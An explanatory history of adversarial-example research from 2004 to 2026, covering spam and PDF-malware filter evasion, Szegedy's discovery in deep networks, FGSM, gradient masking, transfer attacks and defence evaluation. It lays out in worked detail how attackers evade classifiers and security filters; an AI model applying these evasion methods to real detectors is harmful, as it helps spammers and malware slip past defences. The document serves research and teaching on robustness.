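# How adversarial examples became a research field, 2004 to 2026: the discovery, the defences and what drew researchers in

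## What an adversarial example is, and the question about the field's growth

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) illustrates the idea with a photograph of a panda. After a small, calculated change to the pixels, an image-recognition model labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence, though a person still sees a panda. Spam filters, malware detectors and voice assistants have the same weakness. The name dates from 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) reported such inputs for deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini later put the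 literature at more than nine thousand papers.

### Training a classifier and attacking it

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a long list of pixel values, and outputs a probability for each class it can name. The function has adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ, and a deep network can have millions of them. A learning algorithm fits the parameters to a dataset of inputs paired with the correct outputs, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*.

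Fitting the model requires a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a given image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images.

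An attack uses the same loss and the same calculus on a different variable. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side. For an image x with correct label y, training solves

min over θ of loss(θ, x, y),

while an attack holds θ fixed and solves

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y),

where δ is the change to the image and Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value, and those entries tell the attacker which values to raise and which to lower. Anyone who can train a network can compute it with the same software. Carlini, who came from ordinary computer security, found this surprising, because nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled program to find its bugs.

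A toy calculation adapted from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how a tiny change can have a large effect. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is then the list of weights. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers every value with a negative weight by 0.03. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, the score rises by 0.03 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the score by less than 0.1. This is why a model can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a much fainter computed perturbation.

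### The budget

If the size of δ were unlimited, the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest norm δ may have. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, the attacker can change every stored value in the image by up to 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined change across the whole image. With 3,072 values and ε = 0.5, the attacker can change a single value by 127 on the 0 to 255 scale, or all of them by a little over 2 each.

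Three datasets recur throughout the literature. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton describe in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet had over 14 million labelled images, according to a 2014 count by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Its yearly contest used a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.4 million images.

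The customary budget depends on the dataset and the norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of the full range, reasoning that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits.

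Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a reason other than invisibility for keeping perturbations small. An arbitrarily altered image has no known correct label, and paying people to label each one is slow. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies and a computer can do the scoring. On this view, the perturbation budget ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", calls this setup a toy game and prefers a wider definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, including a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag that a state-of-the-art vision model got wrong. Most of the literature uses the narrower definition, a correctly classified image plus a small perturbation.

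Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that real attackers need not respect a norm. They defend the convention because a precise budget makes claims checkable, and because a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. But a model's success within the budget is no evidence that it is safe outside it.

### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

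A budget is one part of a threat model, a description of the attacks a defence is meant to withstand. The other parts are the attacker's goal and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any mistake or a particular one. For example, an intruder trying to get past a face-recognition lock must be recognised as someone with access.

In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack the attacker has no access to the parameters, but usage of the term varies. Some black-box attackers can send the model inputs and see its probabilities, others see only the winning label, and others get no output at all. Security engineers have long assumed that an opponent knows how a system works and that only something replaceable, like a cryptographic key, stays secret. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) apply a version of that rule in *Obfuscated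 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where they say a compelling threat model grants the attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query it.

Black-box attacks are possible largely because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer even between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. An attacker without access to the target's internals can therefore train a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and use them on the target. The attack succeeds more often if the attacker can query the target and train the substitute to imitate its answers.

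A model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would cover every perturbation within the budget, but computing that exactly is intractable in general. Croce and colleagues note that for norm budgets it is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Published figures normally come from particular attacks, and they are upper bounds on the ideal figure because a better attack could lower them.

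Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly. One attack makes it fail on 30 of those 95, leaving 65 correct. A second attack makes it fail on 25 of the 95, including 10 that the first attack also changed to errors. Together the attacks cause errors on 45 images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 50%. Averaging the two results would give 67.5%, which overstates the model's robustness because an attacker can use whichever method works on each image.

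### Why defences are harder to establish than attacks

One successful attack refutes a defence, but no number of failed attacks can rule out that the next will succeed. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They explain that a test that finds n failures shows that at least n inputs cause failure, whereas a security guarantee needs to show that at most n do.

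Checking every possible perturbation is infeasible. A budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each pixel value, or roughly 10^3780 possible images around a single CIFAR-10 photograph. Random sampling is little better because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, but such a proof typically covers only the images already checked.

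An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's strength. Goodfellow and Papernot imagine changing a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" so that it reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient can't make progress. Yet every image that fooled the model before still fools it, and an attacker can find such images using a substitute model. This is called gradient masking, and because of it, a defender who reports a failed attack has to show that the attack was competent.

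If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can train on the results and usually wins, as Goodfellow observes. In practice, the defender deploys a model first and the attacker can then study it. A fair test of a defence is therefore an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. The attack must also stay within the threat model. If a defence claims to withstand ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack that exceeds that limit may be informative, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break.

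Defence may still succeed. In cryptography the defender seems to have the advantage, under reasonable assumptions, and in 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot considered it an open question whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in machine learning. They said the subject was exciting because it had many important open problems.

### Failure, partial success and the growth of the field

That remark bears on why thousands of papers followed the 2013 result. Researchers may have joined the field because the failure was startling, or because there had been enough progress on it to suggest that more work would be worthwhile.

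A demonstration is a result that shows a failure exists, with or without a remedy. A partial defence is a method that reduces the failure under stated conditions and keeps much of that gain under adaptive attack. The standard example is the CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks its creators tried. A broken defence is one whose claimed robustness largely vanished under a later attack. In his talk, Carlini showed a defence from a leading security conference whose model had 92% clean accuracy and, oddly, even higher accuracy under its creators' own attack. He reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

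Some papers are hard to sort this way. Szegedy and colleagues reported the failure and a first attempt to train against it in the same paper. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used training to cut a network's error rate on one kind of adversarial example from 89.4% to 17.9%. That would have looked like a partial defence at the time, but attacks that took many small steps usually fooled models trained this way. Broken defences are also hard to sort, because breaking one demonstrates the original problem again. Goodfellow counts many of them as useful contributions, since they led people to build the stronger attacks that exposed them. Both explanations also depend on timing. Goodfellow says that before about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few researchers were interested in contrived ones.

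If demonstrations of the failure drew researchers in, the number of papers should climb soon after 2013 and 2014, before any defence had survived serious attack, and keep climbing as defences failed. Newcomers should say that the failure itself caught their attention, and other striking failures in machine learning should have attracted many researchers even when nobody had a remedy. If partial success at defence drew them in, there should be few papers in the early years and a sharp rise after 2017, with much of the new work extending the methods that had held up. Comparable failures with no promising remedy should have stayed minor topics, and interest should fall once robust accuracy stops improving. Both causes could also have worked in sequence. If a demonstration attracted the first few dozen people and a workable method attracted the thousands after them, the count should rise modestly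 at first and then more steeply. Machine learning as a whole was also expanding quickly, so a rising count could reflect neither cause, in which case papers on adversarial examples should hold a roughly constant share of all machine learning papers.

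## Attacks on spam and malware filters, 2004 to 2013

Researchers were attacking machine-learning models, and proposing remedies, nearly a decade before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in deep networks. Their first targets were spam filters, which spammers had already learned to get past by adding innocent words to their messages and misspelling suspicious ones, as in "vi@gra". Security researchers call this evasion, which means altering an input at test time so that a classifier gets it wrong.

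### How a few words can defeat a filter

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. In its simplest form, it gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word found in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages gets a weight of ln 8, or about 2.1, and a word more common in legitimate mail gets a negative weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Classifiers that add up weighted features like this are called linear.

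The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that will get the message through:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to total drop in score ≥ gap,

where the gap is the distance between the message's score and the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. Finding it exactly is NP-hard when costs differ, although they give an algorithm that approximates it as closely as the spammer likes. If every added word costs the same, the spammer can simply make the most effective changes first.

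Suppose a filter scores messages using five words. "Prize" has a weight of +6, "free", "click" and "offer" have +1 each, and "meeting" has −6. The filter blocks any message that scores above 2.5. A spam message containing every word except "meeting" scores 9. Misspelling "prize" lowers the score to 3, which is still too high, and no other single change lowers it further. Adding "meeting" as well lowers it to −3, and the message gets through. The spammer therefore needs at least two changes, and the altered message still advertises a free offer.

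Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

They also modified the filter to catch disguised spam. For each incoming message, the modified filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer could have disguised to produce it, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. It missed only 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate ones. Against a spammer who replaced words with synonyms, it missed 164, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

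The remedy depended on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and methods and that the spammer did not expect the filter to adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the modified filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but the contest never settled. Words that spammers overused stopped looking innocent, so spammers dropped them, and the words became useful again.

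Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes one into the other a word at a time. When the filter's decision changes, the attacker has two messages that differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The attacker can then learn about other words by adding them to these messages or removing them, and checking whether the decision changes again.

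From there, the algorithm reduces the number of changes by repeatedly trying to undo one, or to replace two with one, while keeping the message acceptable to the filter. Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting disguise never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. On filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median disguise took 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list, and over half the disguises were within 17% of the minimum. However, the attack was conspicuous because it used a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages. It also failed to get started in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

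A spammer could put the effort into finding one list of words and then use it on millions of messages. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), found that adding random dictionary words made spam look more suspicious, since a lot of spam already contained them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reported to people who ran filters that Lowd and Meek had found random words ineffective. An attacker who instead chose words by comparing their frequency in news articles or online discussions with their frequency in spam could get half of the blocked spam through with 112 to 149 extra words, without sending any test messages. With about 62,000 test messages, an attacker needed only 29 words to beat a naive Bayes filter.

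An attacker needed only nine words to get spam past a maximum entropy filter, another linear model, even though this filter missed 31% less spam in ordinary use. It gave a few words very large weights, and those were the words an attacker most wanted to find.

### Spreading the weight

An obvious response was to limit the influence of any single word. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words. Globerson and Roweis (2006) used game theory to design a learning algorithm that avoids putting too much weight on any single feature. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed distributing the weights as evenly as possible.

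In the five-word example, the sizes of the weights add up to 15. Spreading that total evenly gives each of the four suspicious words a weight of +3 and "meeting" a weight of −3. The threshold stays at 2.5.

| Changes to the spam message | Score with uneven weights | Score with even weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 12 |
| Misspell "prize" | 3 | 9 |
| Also add "meeting" | −3 | 6 |
| Also misspell "free" | −4 | 3 |
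| Also misspell "click" | −5 | 0 |

The spammer now needs four changes instead of two, but the filter has lost information about which words are the strongest evidence. A colleague's email containing "free", "click" and "meeting" scores −4 with the uneven weights and gets through, but with the even weights it scores 3 and the filter blocks it.

The loss can be smaller in practice. Kolcz and Teo trained several classifiers, each on a random subset of the words, and averaged their weights. Some subsets lack the strongest words, so the classifiers trained on them give more weight to weaker ones. In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested this method and bagging, a related method that resamples the training messages instead of the words. On a public collection of about 75,000 emails, bagging made both of their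 text classifiers harder to evade without reducing ordinary accuracy. Averaging over random sets of words helped one classifier slightly and the other not at all. Every spam message still got through when enough words were altered.

Lowd and Meek had more success with frequent retraining. Their best word lists cut the spam blocked by the maximum entropy filter by 99.94%. After they retrained the filter on disguised spam, it blocked almost exactly as much as before the attack. This resembled later adversarial training, but spammers could still look for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed and hoped filters could be retrained faster than spammers could find new words.

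### A small community forms

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on learning systems in general, including attacks that corrupt the training data and attacks that fool a trained model. It also outlined possible defences. Barreno and colleagues later used this taxonomy to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter.

The machine-learning conference NIPS held a workshop on adversarial environments in 2007, which led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. AISec, a yearly workshop on artificial intelligence and security, began soon afterwards. In 2013 the Dagstuhl centre in Germany hosted a workshop on machine learning for computer security.

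The community was still small in 2010, when Biggio and colleagues described its research as "limited and fragmented", with a large gap between theory and applications. They knew of only two papers, one by Globerson and Roweis and one by Kolcz and Teo, that offered practical ways to make a classifier more robust.

### Malicious PDFs and gradient attacks

By then many researchers suspected that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. A linear filter gives a word like "prize" the same weight in every message, so an attacker can work from a fixed list of words to add or avoid. This doesn't work against a nonlinear filter, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the others.

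*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) seemed to confirm this. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector that looks for malware in PDF files by examining their structure, and evaluated it on about 600,000 real files. One version used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores a file by its similarity to training examples, which allows a curved boundary. Their most aggressive attack on this version succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the kernel's transformation of the features was too hard for an attacker to invert.

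In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall reading this result and wondering what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. An attacker can use the gradient of the classifier's score to find the direction in which to change each feature, without inverting the transformation. For an RBF kernel, the gradient has a simple formula.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this idea into a general attack. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. If g(x) is the classifier's score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate, and x⁰ is the original malicious file, the attacker solves

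min over x of g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures the size of the change and d_max is the perturbation budget. The algorithm takes a small step down the gradient, returns to the edge of the budget if it has gone too far, and repeats until the improvement is negligible. It aims for the lowest score it can reach, because a defender could catch a file that only just crossed the boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

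Following the gradient can also lead into regions with few training examples, where the score may be unreliable or flat. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they called mimicry:

min over x of g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ known to the attacker. The function k is largest when x is close to xᵢ, and h sets how quickly k falls with distance. λ sets how strongly the attack pulls x towards files that look legitimate.

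They first illustrated the attack on MNIST digits, making a classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the classifier reliably labelled the altered digit a 7, though it only faintly resembled one. With mimicry, the digit looked like a blend of a 3 and a 7. Biggio and Roli later described these as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the 2013 paper specifies a linear SVM, as does the manual for *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library that reproduces the example.

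The evidence on nonlinear models comes from the PDF experiments, which used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Each feature was the number of times one keyword appeared in a file. Deleting content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added up to 50 keywords.

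Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. The RBF SVM took more additions to evade, but it also failed as more were allowed. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their score was nearly flat for most malicious files, so the attack stopped after a few steps. Adding mimicry gave the attack a direction to follow, and it then evaded the networks far more often. Their apparent robustness was due to gradient masking, a term that became common only some years later.

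The attacker did not need access to the model either. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target, and attacks designed for the substitute worked on the target almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge of it. They suggested adding attack samples to the training data and fitting the classifier more tightly around legitimate files. They warned that better security would probably mean more false alarms.

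These experiments used different features from Šrndić and Laskov's detector, so they did not directly overturn the 0.025% figure. But Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable, which meant their original figure had reflected the weakness of one attack.

### When the field began

Biggio and Roli complain that newer papers on deep networks date the field to 2014, which they call the "primary misconception" about it. They trace the field to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and argue that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered ideas already in use, including substitute models and projected gradient attacks. Goodfellow acknowledges that Biggio and colleagues published their gradient attack earlier in 2013 than Szegedy and colleagues published their findings, but he regards the discoveries as concurrent and has a 2012 email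 that mentions Szegedy's work.

The complaint is right about the ideas, though the earlier field seems to have been much smaller. Biggio and Roli cite ten works when they list the evasion research in their own tradition, while they count more than 150 preprints on adversarial examples and countermeasures in the two years before they wrote. The list of ten is selective, but together with the two practical defences known in 2010, it suggests dozens of active researchers rather than thousands.

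Goodfellow argues that so few people joined because, until about 2013, "mistakes were the rule, not the exception", even on test examples drawn from the same source as the training data. Once models matched people on several image benchmarks, a mistake on an almost unchanged picture became surprising.

Surprise only partly explains the early security work. Dalvi and colleagues' filter missed a fifth of spam before anyone attacked it, and Lowd and Meek set theirs to block 10% of legitimate mail, though some of that came from mislabelled messages. These frequent mistakes did not deter the researchers, because attacks on filters mattered even if they were unsurprising, as spammers were already using them.

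High accuracy did not draw many researchers to the topic either. The text classifiers that Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested in 2010 scored over 0.099 out of a possible 0.1 on a measure of ordinary performance, yet altering a few words could still do serious damage. If Goodfellow is right, accuracy must have mattered in combination with something else. That may have been the size of the audience, since far more machine-learning researchers cared about image recognition than about spam.

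## The discovery in deep networks and the first remedy, 2013 to 2014

In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues brought the problem to the much larger group of researchers who worked on image recognition. Their paper was about what deep networks learn, rather than spam, malware or security, and it reported two findings.

The first finding concerned units, the simple computing elements in a network's layers. Researchers had been interpreting a unit by looking for what the images that activated it most had in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random combinations of units and found that those images had just as much in common, so the information seemed to belong to the layer as a whole.

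Szegedy and colleagues' second finding, about smoothness, was that a network that does well on new photographs often labels a photograph differently after a carefully chosen change too small to see. The label ought to stay the same, because such a change does not alter what the picture shows.

### Searching for the smallest change

Many later attacks fix a perturbation budget and look for the most damaging change within it. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed the mistake they wanted and looked for the smallest change that would cause it. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they wanted to solve

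min over r of ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r in [0, 1]^m,

where r is the change and f gives the network's label. The last condition keeps every pixel value valid.

Solving this exactly is hard, partly because a label changes abruptly and gives no hint of how close the search has come. They therefore used the loss, which changes gradually, and solved

min over r of c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r in [0, 1]^m.

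The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network assigns more probability to the wrong label l. The constant c sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues searched over values of c for a small change that still produced l. For each value they ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses a series of gradients to estimate how a function curves. A deep network's loss has many valleys, so the changes they found were small but not necessarily the smallest. If the loss were convex, with a single valley, this method would find the smallest change.

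They tried the method on AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel value, was 0.0065, or less than two levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They had picked the photographs at random, and reported that the search succeeded for every image and network they tried.

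### Distortion and transfer on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues made their most detailed measurements on MNIST. They trained several small models and calculated the average distortion needed to make each one misclassify every training image. Some were linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. One used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it.

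| Model | Error on ordinary test images | Average distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, heavier weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on a 400-unit autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A distortion of 0.058 is about 15 grey levels per pixel. Weight decay made the linear models harder to fool but much less accurate on ordinary inputs. The deep networks made far fewer ordinary mistakes than the linear model with light weight decay, yet about the same distortion fooled them. Depth therefore didn't protect the networks, and apparently it didn't cause the problem either.

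Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of the 200-unit network to zero.

They then tested each model on the examples made for the others. Those made for the 200-unit network caused a 20.3% error rate in the 100-unit network, while those made for the 100-unit network caused only 6.6% in the 200-unit network. Larger Gaussian noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either. Some of the other error rates overstate the examples' effect. For example, the linear model with extreme weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training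 images.

To check whether transfer depended on shared training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on the first half raised the error of a network trained on the second from 2.1% to 5.9%. The effect was small, perhaps because the examples had only just crossed the first network's decision boundary. When they enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. So the direction of the change affected the second network's errors too, even though the two networks shared no training images.

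### A remedy in the same paper

Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples. They compared this to hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of finding the training cases a model gets wrong and giving them more emphasis. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. A network with two layers of 100 units trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for networks of that size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

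These are error rates on ordinary digits. Szegedy and colleagues did not report whether the retrained network was any harder to fool, so the remedy's value as a defence was unknown. For the improvement in accuracy, they called it essential to perturb the outputs of each layer and use the perturbed outputs to train the layers above. Perturbing the images alone brought no improvement.

They also suggested, but did not test, a second remedy, which was to penalise each layer during training for how much it could magnify a change in its input. They calculated upper bounds on this magnification for AlexNet. The bounds for its eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product was nearly 800,000. A small enough bound would guarantee that there are no adversarial examples, though a large one does not prove that they exist. Penalising the bounds is close to the idea behind some of the certified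 defences that came later.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might lie in pockets so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, but so densely scattered that almost every image is near one, much as every real number is near a rational number. A network with such pockets would have to be an extremely irregular, nonlinear function.

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument generalises the earlier example of a weighted sum. Adding a change η turns the score w·x into w·x + w·η. If every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the score rises by

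ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The budget ε limits each pixel separately, so it stays the same however many pixels there are, while the total effect grows with n.

A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score shifts by

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5.

With random signs, the typical shift grows only with the square root of n:

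0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03.

If the score is the log-odds between two classes, the aligned change multiplies the odds by about 36,000, while the random one changes them by about 3%. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the aligned change would shift the score by only about 0.2 with the same weights and budget.

Many parts of a deep network are nearly linear by design, although the network as a whole is not a weighted sum. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit, the kind Goodfellow and colleagues used in most of their experiments, outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Engineers prefer such units because their near-linearity makes networks easier to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that it also makes networks easy to attack.

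### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is roughly linear near an image, the attacker doesn't need a long search. The gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights, and a single step gives the adversarial example:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so the attack moves every pixel by the full ε, even pixels that have little influence. This is the best choice under an ℓ∞ constraint, which limits each pixel's change separately. FGSM needs one gradient computation, while L-BFGS needs many. The panda image that the network misclassified as a gibbon was an FGSM example with ε = 0.007.

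On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network to 89.4%. The maxout network assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, FGSM raised the error rate of another maxout network to 87.15%.

The success of such a crude attack supported the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues found further support when they varied ε for one image while keeping the direction fixed. The network's scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of values. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, moving a little further should often have restored the correct label.

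Under this explanation, adversarial examples transfer because different models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation in one direction harms them all. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the maxout network's adversarial examples to a shallow linear classifier and to an RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer, though not the only one.

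The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples made against it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was unusually low, at 1.2%. However, RBF networks do not generalise well. Goodfellow and colleagues also found the deeper versions they tried hard to train, and they saw a tension between ease of training and resistance to attack.

### How the explanation has fared

Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the most detailed early criticism in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that adding pixels increases the original score w·x as well as the attacker's contribution w·η, so the attacker gains nothing if both grow in proportion. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels square, giving about 50 times as many inputs, and found that the change needed to fool a linear classifier was just as visible as before. However, they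 enlarged the images by interpolation, so the extra pixels carried little new information, and photographs with more real detail might behave differently.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image was half random noise and half solid black or white, and the classifier had to classify the solid half as black or white. It learned to ignore the noise, so its answer changed only if the solid half changed colour, which a person would notice too. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. They proposed instead that images occupy a thin region of the space of possible inputs, and that a boundary can tilt until it lies very close to that region without causing more errors on ordinary images.

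Some later theory supports a version of the linear view. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one gradient step is enough to change the output of a network with random weights. The step only needs to be about 1/√d as long as the input, where d is the number of values in the input. For an image with 150,528 values, that is about 1/388 of the image's length. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended such proofs to networks with more layers. Neither result covers trained networks, but both help explain why attacks are so easy to find, whereas proofs that adversarial examples exist do not.

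The best-known rival explanation came from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that images contain faint patterns, which they called non-robust features, that predict the correct label but are unrecognisable to people. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, and an attacker can reverse these features with a tiny change to the image.

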